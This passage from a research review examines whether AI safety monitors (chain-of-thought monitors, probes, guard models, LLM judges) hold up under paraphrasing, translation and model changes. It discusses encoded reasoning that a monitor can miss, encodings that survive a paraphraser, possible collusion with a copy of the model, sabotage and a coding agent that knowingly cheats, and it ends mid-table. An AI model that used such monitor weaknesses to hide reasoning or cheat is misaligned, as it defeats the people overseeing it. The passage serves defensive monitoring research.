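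Other monitors may depend more on the wording of the trace. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, gave six open models multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite monitor then looked for signs that the model had followed the cue. It missed few of these cases but raised many false alarms when the model had kept its original answer. The false-alarm score for Qwen3-14B was 54.7%.

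That figure is rough because it multiplies the share of all outputs flagged by the share of answers kept, which gives the true rate of such alarms only if flagging is unrelated to whether the answer was kept. Yang and colleagues attribute the alarms to the monitor's sensitivity to local wording. If they are right, a paraphrase that softens a mention of the cue could change the monitor's verdict, but they didn't test this.

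The same study found that compressing the reasoning made models more likely to follow a cue without mentioning it, while longer explanations reduced the number of cases the monitor missed. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), however, compared several ways of training models to reason more briefly and found that they mostly preserved monitorability. Where monitorability fell, the drop depended on how much shorter the reasoning was than the base model's, not on its absolute length, so one model could write more than another and still be harder to monitor.

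Both studies changed how the model reasons, whereas a summariser shortens a finished trace. A model trained to be brief may still write down the steps it needs, but a summariser can leave them out. The finding about relative length suggests that heavy summarising is more likely to weaken monitoring than light editing, though only a direct test could confirm this.

Developers may test a monitor on the reasoning in a model's visible answer because it is easier to obtain, but good results there may not carry over to private reasoning or to summaries of it. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* (2026) compared private and visible reasoning in six models. The two differed in features such as self-talk, checking and backtracking, and for some models one or two features were enough to tell them apart with over 90% accuracy.

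A monitor could also pass a paraphrase test without using the reasoning. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, a monitor identified when a hint had changed a model's answer, but a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well.

### Roger's experiment with paraphrased reasoning

There is more evidence on the second question, whether the model needs its exact words. A model might, for example, record an intermediate result by using a numbered list instead of bullet points, and rely on that choice later. Researchers call this encoded reasoning, and a monitor could miss that part of the reasoning even if it read every word.

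In 2025 Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, tested for this in an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The experiment had four steps.

1. Collect 10,000 pieces of reasoning, called scratchpads, in which the model had solved a maths problem correctly.
2. Have an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them. Its instructions standardised the format, and random sampling varied the wording.
3. Train one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the original scratchpads and another on the paraphrases.
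4. Compare how often each copy solves problems from MATH, a standard benchmark, on the first attempt.

The copy trained on paraphrases performed about as well as the copy trained on the original wording. If the original wording had contained a useful code, paraphrasing would have scrambled it, and the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse. Four weaker base models scored lower overall, but they too did about as well with paraphrases as with originals.

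The reasoning itself was essential. Training on empty scratchpads gave poor results, as did training a model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, so extra computing time alone didn't explain the benefit.

Roger also estimated how much a hidden code could be contributing. Suppose the code adds E points of accuracy and paraphrasing destroys a share b of that benefit. The difference between the two copies is then

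gap = b · E, so E = gap / b

Roger thought that paraphrasing had broken at least 20% of any link between wording and later reasoning, so E could be at most five times the gap, or about 7 points. That implies a gap of about 1.4 points. Reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points.

The estimate is less precise than it looks. The test used 1,500 samples, so if accuracy was around 80%, a true gap of just over 4 points would also be within sampling error, which would raise the limit to about 21 points. The 20% figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. Roger also acknowledged that a small part of the visible reasoning might account for most of the 50 points, which would leave more of the rest open to doubt.

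### Objections and replies

One objection was that the experiment covered only maths, where a model may not need hidden reasoning, especially without pressure to be brief. Roger replied that developers could already control the length of this model's reasoning, so the result is evidence against the idea that even mild length control leads to a lot of hidden reasoning. But the experiment used scratchpads generated under a generous length limit, and Roger agreed that shorter ones would be worth testing.

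Another objection was that the paraphraser, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is closely related to the model under test, so it might share the code and preserve it. Roger agreed that the choice wasn't ideal but thought it very unlikely that the older model could recognise and keep such a code. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had often failed to paraphrase long texts.

A paraphraser could also preserve a code without recognising it. If it turned every numbered list into bullet points and every bulleted list into plain paragraphs, the new format would carry the same information, and a model trained on the paraphrases could learn to use it. Roger replied that standardising the format and sampling at random should break many such links. For example, turning both kinds of list into bullet points removes the difference between them. Nobody measured how many links survived, which is why the 20% assumption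 matters.

Anthropic has since repeated the test on a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's 2026 system card, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 to paraphrase the reasoning in 9,000 maths transcripts. Performance was again very similar with original and paraphrased reasoning. The transcripts came from an earlier version of the model, but it had already completed most of its reinforcement learning, so Anthropic expects the final version to behave similarly.

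The repeat makes it less likely that the first result was a quirk of one model. The first two objections still apply, because the test again used maths and a paraphraser from the same family. Anthropic also notes that a model without encoded reasoning may still leave out information that a monitor needs.

### Paraphrasing while the model reasons

A more direct test would be to paraphrase each passage as soon as the model finishes it and make the model continue from the new version, so that it could never use its own earlier wording. Roger tried this informally and found the results hard to interpret because the procedure itself distracted the model. Just asking it to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, with no paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%. A model may also do worse when the preceding text is unlike anything it would write, even if its original wording contained no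 hidden code.

One suggested remedy is to train the model to work with the paraphraser first, so that the rewritten text is familiar. Roger worried that the model might then learn an encoding that survives paraphrasing.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, paraphrased models' reasoning partway through a task. To check the paraphrases, they had GPT-5.1 compare 100 from each subject with the originals, and it judged 98% equivalent in science, 93% in maths and 92% in logic. So even a careful paraphraser may change the reasoning in a few per cent of cases, and some loss of performance could come from those errors.

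The Redwood Research paper *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), by Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, describes the accuracy loss that von Recum and colleagues found as moderate, and gives the removal of hedge words as one cause. A phrase such as "I'm not sure this is right" has a readable meaning and may lead the model to check its work. If removing it lowers accuracy, the paraphrase has lost ordinary content, and the drop isn't evidence of a hidden code. Removing such phrases may also deprive a monitor of a useful sign of doubt.

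Unchanged performance after paraphrasing is easier to interpret than a drop. It suggests that whatever the paraphraser removed wasn't important for the task. A drop could mean that the original wording held hidden information, that the paraphraser made mistakes, or that the model struggled with an unfamiliar style.

### Paraphrase invariance in safety arguments

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, considers how paraphrasing could support a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The proposed argument is that the model can't carry out the dangerous task without written reasoning, and that a monitor will detect any written reasoning about the task. Encoded reasoning would undermine the second claim.

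Schulz distinguishes between paraphrasing during training and paraphrasing only once the model is in use. Paraphrasing during training rewards clear writing, because the paraphraser will probably garble an unclear passage and lower the model's score. But with enough training, the model may learn an encoding that that particular paraphraser preserves.

| When the paraphraser is used | What good performance suggests | Main weakness |
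|---|---|---|
| During training and use | The model can work with this paraphraser | The model may have learned an encoding that survives it |
| Only in use | The model probably doesn't depend on wording that the paraphraser removes | Performance may fall just because the text is unfamiliar |
| One paraphraser in training, a very different one in use | Any encoding learned in training probably doesn't matter in use | Both paraphrasers may preserve the same patterns |

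Schulz prefers the second option if the model can do it without losing performance, and suggests the third if training without a paraphraser leads to encoded reasoning. Schulz claims only that success would give some confidence, and the roadmap includes no new experiments on either option.

Sheffield and colleagues discuss a stricter property they call paraphrase invariance. A model has it if its behaviour and performance stay similar when a paraphraser rewrites every intermediate piece of reasoning. The paraphraser could change more than the wording, for example by substituting a random number if the reasoning contained a 20-digit number with no clear source.

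Sheffield and colleagues' main proposal is a measure of how much step-by-step computation a model can do without passing through human-readable text. They considered including paraphrase invariance in the definition but decided against it. They want developers to be able to calculate the measure from a model's design before training, and paraphrase invariance can only be tested afterwards. They are also unsure how well current models would meet a strong version of the requirement. They still recommend that companies test for paraphrase invariance.

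Using a paraphraser permanently would take a lot of extra computation, because models normally store the results of processing earlier text and each rewrite makes some of those results useless. Sheffield and colleagues therefore expect developers to reserve it for important security applications or use it for spot checks. A developer could run some tasks with and without the paraphraser and look for substantial differences in the results. This might reveal subtle sabotage that a model has to plan carefully and repeat across many tasks, but it could easily miss a single rare act.

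Choosing a paraphraser is also difficult. A weak model may miss important details, while a copy of the suspected model might cooperate with the original. And paraphrasing doesn't remove information carried by the content of the reasoning.

Passing these tests is not a reason to discard a model's original reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model may include true information it doesn't need for the task, and that a paraphraser could remove it. The coding agent in the earlier example might have added, "The user probably wouldn't want this." It could finish the job equally well without that sentence, but a monitor would lose a strong sign that the agent knew it was cheating.

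## Translation and monitors of all three kinds

Translation can put a text into a language that the model, the monitor or both handle poorly, whereas a paraphrase stays in the original language, which both usually handle well. Translation is also more likely to change the text's meaning.

### Why translation is harder than paraphrase

Models are trained on far more text in some languages than in others. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) groups languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The paper calls a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive, as French and Japanese do, and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%, as Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba do.

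Tokenisers also split some languages into much smaller pieces than others. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, translated a set of English prompts and counted the Qwen2.5-7B tokens per English word. They found 1.07 for Mandarin and 8.19 for Telugu. At those rates, a 12-word request would become about 13 tokens in Mandarin and 98 in Telugu. A probe that reads only the last token depends on the model having combined the meaning of all the tokens at that position.

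Translators make mistakes that matter for safety. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers to rate 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations in MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful prompts. About 11% had noticeable problems. In some of the worst cases, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car" and "roofie a drink" had become "steal a drink".

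Even a correct translation can sound stronger or weaker than the original. In Singapore, "jump down MRT track", a reference to the city's metro, is a common way to express frustration. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in *Lost in Localization* that most guard models treat it as a serious sign of self-harm. Conversely, native speakers in the study by Zhang and colleagues found some perfectly translated prompts less threatening or less specific than the English originals.

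### Small losses in high-stakes and deception probes

In a January 2026 project for BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, Wiryadi tested McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probes on Indonesian translations without retraining them. The average AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma 3 12B. The drop from synthetic training conversations to realistic ones was much larger, between 6% and 13%.

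This is encouraging for the company in the opening example, which launched a product in Indonesia. But that company also used a fine-tuned and compressed model, while Wiryadi changed only the language. The AUROC also doesn't measure whether the Indonesian scores shifted relative to the threshold.

*Rift* makes the stronger claim that the signature of deception is language-independent, as far as the paper can measure. It trained a probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B to separate lies from honest answers in English about capital cities, then applied it to Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The AUROC was 1.000 in all four. The prompts that produced lies were longer, but padding the honest ones to the same length, about 73 tokens, didn't change the result.

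A simpler explanation is that the probe detected the instruction to lie. The honest prompts contained no such instruction, and the instruction's meaning would survive translation. When *Rift* trained probes on role-play lies in English and tested them on lies told in a bluffing game, or the reverse, the average AUROC within a model family was 0.873. It didn't repeat that test in other languages. The multilingual experiment also used one small model, one type of fact and no low-resource language, so it provides little evidence about spontaneous deception in Swahili.

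Padding had a much larger effect when *Rift* moved probes between model families. A Qwen probe's score on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to almost zero. Either the high cross-family scores mentioned earlier depend partly on prompt length, or the padding itself disturbs Phi-3.

### How easy harmless examples hide a loss

Aziz and colleagues tested many more languages. They computed the direction between the activations for harmful and harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages, then measured how well it separated the two kinds of prompt in 23 languages on three models. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, including many in which the models often failed to refuse harmful prompts. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. The researchers concluded that, in these low-resource languages, the models often encode that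 a prompt is harmful but don't refuse it.

Their harmless prompts were plainly harmless, though, and differed from the harmful ones in style and topic. Researchers call such examples easy negatives. Hard negatives are harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, such as XSTest's question about killing a Python process.

Balani and Panda compared the two in September 2026. They trained two probes on English prompts, one to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions and the other to separate look-alike safe and unsafe requests from XSTest. They then translated the prompts into nine other languages with a Meta translation model and tested both probes without retraining. The table shows AUROCs for eight of the ten languages on Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere.

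| Language | Easy negatives, Qwen | Hard negatives, Qwen | Hard negatives, Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

A developer who tested with easy negatives would see almost no loss in any language, even though the Amharic probe does little better than chance on hard negatives. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the Qwen figures imply recall at 1% false positives of about 94% in English, 41% in Hindi, 11% in Swahili and 2% in Amharic.

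A simple model shows how easy negatives can hide so much. Harmful prompts score 3 higher than harmless ones on a feature that tracks harm. Easy negatives also differ from harmful prompts by 4 on a second feature, which tracks style and topic. Each feature has a standard deviation of 1. In the model, translation reduces the harm gap from 3 to 0.5 but does not change the style gap. In each case, the probe is the best linear one for the English data.

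| Harmless examples | AUROC in English | AUROC after translation |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (differ in harm and style) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hard (differ only in harm) | 0.98 | 0.64 |

The model has lost five-sixths of the harm signal, but a test with easy negatives barely shows the loss because style still separates the classes. Even prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.688 on Balani and Panda's easy set, compared with 0.534 on the hard set.

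Translation quality doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly the same score, yet AUROC dropped between easy and hard negatives by 0.208 in Telugu, but only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. However, this check can miss mistranslations of single words, which matter most here because many XSTest prompts depend on one word with two meanings. A literal translation of "kill" could make a harmless question about software nonsensical or violent while leaving most of the sentence intact.

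Tokenisation may explain part of the loss, since languages that needed more tokens per word tended to lose more. Hindi is an exception. On Qwen, it needed slightly more tokens than Amharic but lost only 0.069, while Amharic lost 0.416. Nine languages are too few to separate the effect of tokenisation from that of scarce training data.

Balani and Panda conclude that the model's representation of harm itself degrades. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they never trained a probe on the other languages. The signal could still be present in Amharic but lie along a different direction, as it did after fine-tuning in Duan's experiments. The hard-negative probe on Qwen also read a later layer than the easy-negative probe (layer 23 of 28, compared with layer 13), and later layers may differ more between languages. The result is equally bad for an operator with a frozen English probe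 under either explanation, but whether retraining would help depends on which one is right.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured the directions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They computed the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts in English and in each African language, then calculated how much of the English difference reappeared in the African language. The share was under 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and 27% for Swahili on Llama. It was negative in six combinations, which means harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction. Having native speakers rewrite the prompts with local references changed these figures by only a few points.

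Those results are hard to reconcile with the high AUROCs that Aziz and colleagues report for some of the same languages. The two teams used different prompts and layers, and Aziz and colleagues derived their direction from ten languages instead of English alone. Any of these differences could have affected the results. Oppong and colleagues also measured average positions, which can't be converted directly into a detection rate.

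### Guard models in Arabic, Malay and Tamil

A guard model has to understand the language of the text it checks. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduces a family of guard models from Alibaba and compares several guards on RTP-LX, a benchmark of harmful prompts in 40 languages. The table shows F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Guard | English | French | Indonesian | Arabic | Average of 30 other languages |
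|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 74.8 | 41.5 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 49.4 | 50.7 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | 91.6 | 90.6 | 73.8 | 84.8 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1 | 90.8 | 75.3 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 74.8 | 68.9 | 54.9 | 43.5 | 43.9 |

Of the guards in the table, WildGuard scores highest in English and lowest in Arabic, where its F1 is 17.3. If it raised no false alarms in Arabic, that score would mean it caught about 9% of the harmful prompts.

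Llama Guard 3's scores vary least between languages, but only because they are low in all of them. By the same calculation, its English score corresponds to catching about a third of harmful prompts. A developer who looked only at the change between languages would choose it over Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode, whose score drops slightly more in Arabic but is still 42 points higher there.

How much Qwen3Guard's score drops in translation can depend heavily on where the developer sets the threshold for unsafe. The guard labels each prompt safe, unsafe or controversial. Strict mode counts controversial prompts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. From English to Arabic, the 8B guard loses 3.7 points in strict mode and 31.3 in loose mode, although both modes use the same labels. In Arabic, it apparently still flags many prompts but more often labels them controversial instead of unsafe.

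Results also depend on the test. On a benchmark of replies in the same report, WildGuard falls from 74.5 in English to 44.4 in Arabic, while Qwen3Guard 4B in strict mode falls only from 79.3 to 78.6. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports WildGuard scores of 82.2 in English and 78.0 in Arabic. WildGuard therefore loses about 30 points on one test and 4 on the other, so a single benchmark can't establish that a guard works in Arabic.

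Both of those comparisons come from developers of rival guards. Chua and colleagues, who built RabakBench, had no guard of their own in their comparison. Most of them work for Singapore's government technology agency. RabakBench contains 1,341 texts in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, with translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They tested 13 guards, six of which are in the table.

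| Guard | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |

WildGuard's score in Tamil means it caught fewer than 2% of the unsafe texts, and Amazon's commercial service did no better in Tamil or Chinese. An operator who saw so few flags could easily conclude that users were behaving well.

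High scores are harder to interpret, because 76.6% of the texts are unsafe. A guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 87, which is higher than any score in the table. Llama Guard 4 scores 13 points higher in Tamil than in Singlish, which could mean that it separates safe from unsafe text better in Tamil or that it flags more Tamil text. The false-positive rate in each language would show which.

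About a fifth of the Singlish texts also came from a search for examples that five guards, including Llama Guard 3 and Amazon's service, got wrong. That probably lowers those two guards' Singlish scores and makes their losses in other languages look smaller than they are.

Results vary similarly among African languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tests how well guards apply written policies to conversations in these languages. The guards misclassified 19% of conversations in Swahili and 41% in Ewe. They generally scored better when only the conversation was translated than when the policy was translated too, though not as well as when both were in English. Operators may therefore do better to keep the policy in English when the conversation is in another language.

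### When the monitored model behaves differently

The alarm rate can also change between languages because the monitored model does. Zhang and colleagues studied this with 1.9 million responses to MultiJail prompts in ten languages. They tested 61 configurations of commercial models, where a configuration is a model with particular sampling settings. Their statistical model gives the probability of a safe response as

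P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the configuration's general safety, δ is its adjustment for the language, β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the language's general difficulty, and τ is any extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but severe mistranslations were overrepresented among the extreme cases. In 12 of 30 extreme cases with perfect translations, native speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to an American institution. That sample is too small to show how common such mismatches are.

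In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model was least safe in English, so the common expectation that models are least safe in low-resource languages held for only some models. Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. A guard that raised fewer alarms on Grok's Bengali replies than on its English ones could therefore be working correctly.

The study also compared an LLM judge, GPT-5.2, with two human reviewers on 300 responses spread over the ten languages. The judge agreed with the reviewers on 93–97% of the responses. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.80–0.83, compared with 0.96 in a separate check in English. The reviewers relied on Google Translate for some languages, so their errors may explain part of the difference. Thirty responses per language were also too few to rule out a serious weakness in one of them.

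### The language of the reasoning

Many models reason in English whatever the language of the prompt, so a chain-of-thought monitor may never receive text in the user's language. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to make open models reason in the language of the question, either by asking for it in the prompt or by supplying the opening sentence of the reasoning in that language. The table shows the share of Qwen3-32B's reasoning sentences that were in the requested language.

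| Requested language | Asked in the prompt | Opening sentence supplied |
|---|---|---|
| German | 1% | 59% |
| French | 1% | 50% |
| Hindi | 0% | 67% |
| Swahili | 2% | 91% |
| Arabic | 70% | 78% |
| Chinese | 81% | 88% |

When a model ignored the request, it usually reasoned in English. This helps an operator whose monitor works best in English, but developers may train models not to do it. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) notes that the developers of two reasoning models, Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1, reward the models for keeping to one language. If such a reward keeps the reasoning in the user's language, users can read it more easily, but the monitor has to work in languages it may never have been tested on.

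The quality of the reasoning also varies with the language it is written in. Zhao and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model questions in one language along with reasoning it had written in another. On school maths problems, accuracy on Telugu questions rose to 87% with Chinese reasoning, while accuracy on Chinese questions fell to 40% with Telugu reasoning. A monitor reading the Telugu version would have had worse reasoning to examine, however well it knew Telugu.

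Another test changed a number in the last sentence of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave the changed number as its answer in 12% of English cases and 40–61% of cases in ten other languages. Its answers therefore seem to follow the written reasoning more closely outside English, which in principle makes that reasoning more informative. This doesn't hold for every model, since Qwen3-32B rarely copied the changed number in any language except Telugu.

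*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that treats a change of language as a failure of legibility. A language model grades each piece of reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. Legibility is whether the person who wrote the prompt could follow the reasoning without help, and coverage is whether the reasoning contains every step needed to reach the answer. Complete German reasoning about an English question scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. Reasoning in a mixture of languages scores 1 or 2 for legibility.

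The Google DeepMind team chose this rule because an unexpected change of language is an anomaly worth flagging, but they acknowledge that a later version could accept any high-resource language. Under this rule, a model that answers Hindi questions with clear English reasoning would score 0, even though a monitor that reads English could read it all. The score measures what the user can read, so it poorly predicts how well an automatic monitor will do.

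No published study seems to have measured how often a chain-of-thought monitor catches misbehaviour in reasoning that isn't in English. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* tests guard models on reasoning, but only in English, and gives F1 scores of 72.0 for Llama Guard 3 and 84.0 for Qwen3Guard 4B in strict mode. The closest evidence is how guard models perform in other languages, and those results suggest that the loss in detection could be anything from negligible to almost total.

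### Translating first, retraining or resetting thresholds

An operator can translate everything into English before the monitor reads it. For a guard as weak in Arabic as WildGuard was on RTP-LX, even an imperfect translator should help. If the guard catches 88% of harmful prompts in English and translation spoils a tenth of them, it would still catch about 79%. But translation errors aren't random. Chua and colleagues found that most standard translation models either tone down toxic text or mistranslate local slang, so they may distort the most harmful messages most. They recommend training guards on local text instead of relying only on translation, though they didn't compare the two approaches.

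Translating text into English works less well for a probe, because the operator would have to run the model again on the English version. The probe would then read how the model processes the translation, not how it processed the original. That may be enough to detect a harmful request, but it could miss deception that occurs only in the original language.

A monitor trained on many languages doesn't need a translator when it is in use. PolyGuard-Qwen 7B, a guard trained for 17 languages, scores 91.2 in English and 84.9 in Arabic on RTP-LX. Its training languages aren't its only difference from WildGuard, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of multilingual training. A much smaller PolyGuard averaged only 51.6 on RabakBench, which suggests that multilingual data can't make up for a weak model or for languages missing from the data. Good data is also scarcest in the languages where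 monitors need it most. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) makes this point about African languages.

Training a probe on examples in one low-resource language can help it in others. When Aziz and colleagues added one such language to the training data of a probe for Gemma 2 9B, the average F1 was 0.912 on that language and 0.908 on the other low-resource languages. On Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 0.804 and 0.628, so the benefit depends on the model.

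The easiest remedy is to set a separate threshold for each language. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource languages, but still mostly higher than harmless prompts. A threshold set on high-resource languages therefore misses many harmful prompts in low-resource ones. Choosing a new threshold with one or two harmful and harmless examples per language often raised the F1 score, but that is too few examples to enforce a strict limit on false alarms.

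A new threshold doesn't help where the monitor's ranking has failed, as it did on the Amharic look-alikes in Balani and Panda's test. An operator should therefore first check the AUROC on hard negatives in each language, then reset the threshold where the ranking still works and translate or retrain where it doesn't. Setting a threshold for each language also requires software to identify each message's language, which is difficult in places like Singapore, where people mix several languages in a sentence.

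## How to test whether a monitor is invariant

Published results vary so much between monitors, models and languages that operators can't look up how much accuracy a particular monitor will lose. They have to test it themselves, in six steps.

1. Name the change exactly, for example "the 4-bit copy, reading Indonesian prompts".
2. Build matched pairs, each containing the same case before and after the change. A pair could be one prompt in two languages, or one text read by the old model and the new one.
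3. Confirm that both halves of each pair have the same correct label.
4. Run the monitor several times on identical input to measure how often its verdict changes anyway.
5. Score both halves with the threshold already in use, and count the flips in each direction.
6. Reset the threshold on separate harmless cases from the new condition, then score again.

Step 5 measures what would happen if the operator launched the changed system without adjusting the monitor. If the monitor fails step 5 but passes step 6, its scores have shifted and a new threshold is enough. If it fails both, its ranking of cases has probably got worse, and the operator has to repair or retrain it.

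Resetting a threshold might take more data than people expect. If 10 of 1,000 harmless cases raise an alarm, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.5% to 1.8%.

### An idea from software testing

Comparing pairs of outputs is an old way to test programs whose correct output nobody knows. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a large network. It is hard to check that a route is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. If the program gives two different distances, at least one is wrong.

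Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied this idea to language models with a method called CheckList. In its invariance tests, the input is changed in a way that preserves the label, and the prediction should stay the same. For instance, changing the place name in a tweet to an airline shouldn't change whether the tweet is classified as positive or negative. A commercial Google model failed this test on 20.8% of tweets. CheckList also has directional tests, where the prediction should move in a known direction or at least not move the other way. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet shouldn't make its score more positive.

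These tests are easy to run because they work on unlabelled data, but a program can pass by giving the same wrong answer twice. A safety test therefore needs labels. It also needs some control pairs in which the correct label changes, such as a harmful request and a harmless one with the same structure. Weng and colleagues included such a control when they made a judge's policy more lenient.

### Checking that the label survived

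A careless paraphrase can make a monitor look worse than it is. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a control in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. A model read 2,000 summaries of loan applications containing no hidden messages and decided whether to accept or reject each application. It then did the same with paraphrases that another model had written under either mild or more aggressive instructions.

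| Summaries | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on "accept" cases | Accuracy on "reject" cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Mild paraphrase | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Aggressive paraphrase | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Overall accuracy fell by only three points under the aggressive paraphraser, but accuracy on "reject" cases fell by eight. The paraphraser made exact figures vague or dropped them, turned annual expenses into monthly ones, and changed 12 years to "a decade and a half". Many of the lost details, such as high expenses, were reasons to reject the application.

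The paraphraser had removed some of the evidence. If "reject" were a monitor's alarm, a tester who trusted these paraphrases would attribute the missed bad cases to rewording alone. The decision model's sensitivity to wording may also have contributed, but accuracy figures alone can't separate the two causes.

In large automated tests, too, a faulty paraphrase can count as a failure of the model. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) ran about 561,000 tests using 36 kinds of change to the input. It used a language model to make the more complex changes, such as paraphrases, and relied on preliminary checks instead of formally validating them.

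Using a language model to filter out bad paraphrases can also remove most of the good ones. A much stricter setting raised the precision of Pinneri and Louizos's filter from 64% to 92%, but the filter then kept only 6.5% of the pairs that were close in meaning. The paraphrases that remain may also be the mildest rewordings, which would make the test too easy.

People therefore have to check at least some of the labels. A reviewer should label each version without seeing the other version or the monitor's verdict. Software can first look for changed numbers, units, names and negations, since these changes are easy to find and often alter the meaning.

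Reviewers also have to check pairs whose verdict didn't flip. If a paraphrase turned a harmful reply into a harmless one and the monitor flagged both, the second flag is a mistake. Reviewers who check only the flips would remove flips that only look like failures but leave these false successes in. If they can't check every pair, they should check all the flips and a random sample of the rest.

### Repeat noise and flip rates

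Some verdicts differ between runs even when nothing meaningful has changed. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on the same benchmark questions with the same settings, and 1.3% of its answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Using different software, fewer chips or an older chip changed 2.4–2.8% of them. Tiny rounding differences can alter a word and then everything after it, even though in theory none of these changes affects the model's output.

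LLM judges have the same problem. The audit by Zhou and colleagues found noise floors from 0.3% to 4.8%. Results can also vary more between runs on the changed text than on the original, so the tester should run the judge several times on both. Linear probes vary much less when the text is fixed.

The excess flip rate that Weng and colleagues report subtracts this run-to-run noise, but the noise must be measured with the same kind of comparison as the flip rate. Suppose a judge departs from its usual verdict in 3% of runs. Two single runs then disagree about 6% of the time, but a single run disagrees with a majority vote of three only about 3% of the time. A tester who compares one new verdict with a majority vote on the original, and then subtracts 6% rather than 3%, will make the judge look more stable than it is.

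The number of paraphrases matters too. If each paraphrase has an independent probability p of flipping the verdict, the share of n-paraphrase sets that contain at least one flip is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 2%, this gives 10% for five paraphrases, 18% for ten and 33% for twenty. The monitor is the same in each case, so a flip rate counted by set means little without the set size. Repeat noise also accumulates this way: a judge that gives a different verdict on 1% of reruns would show at least one change in about 10% of ten-run sets, even without paraphrasing.

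Real flips are rarely independent. The table shows how the same average of 2% can look when each reply has ten paraphrases.

| How the flips fall | Sets with at least one flip |
|---|---|
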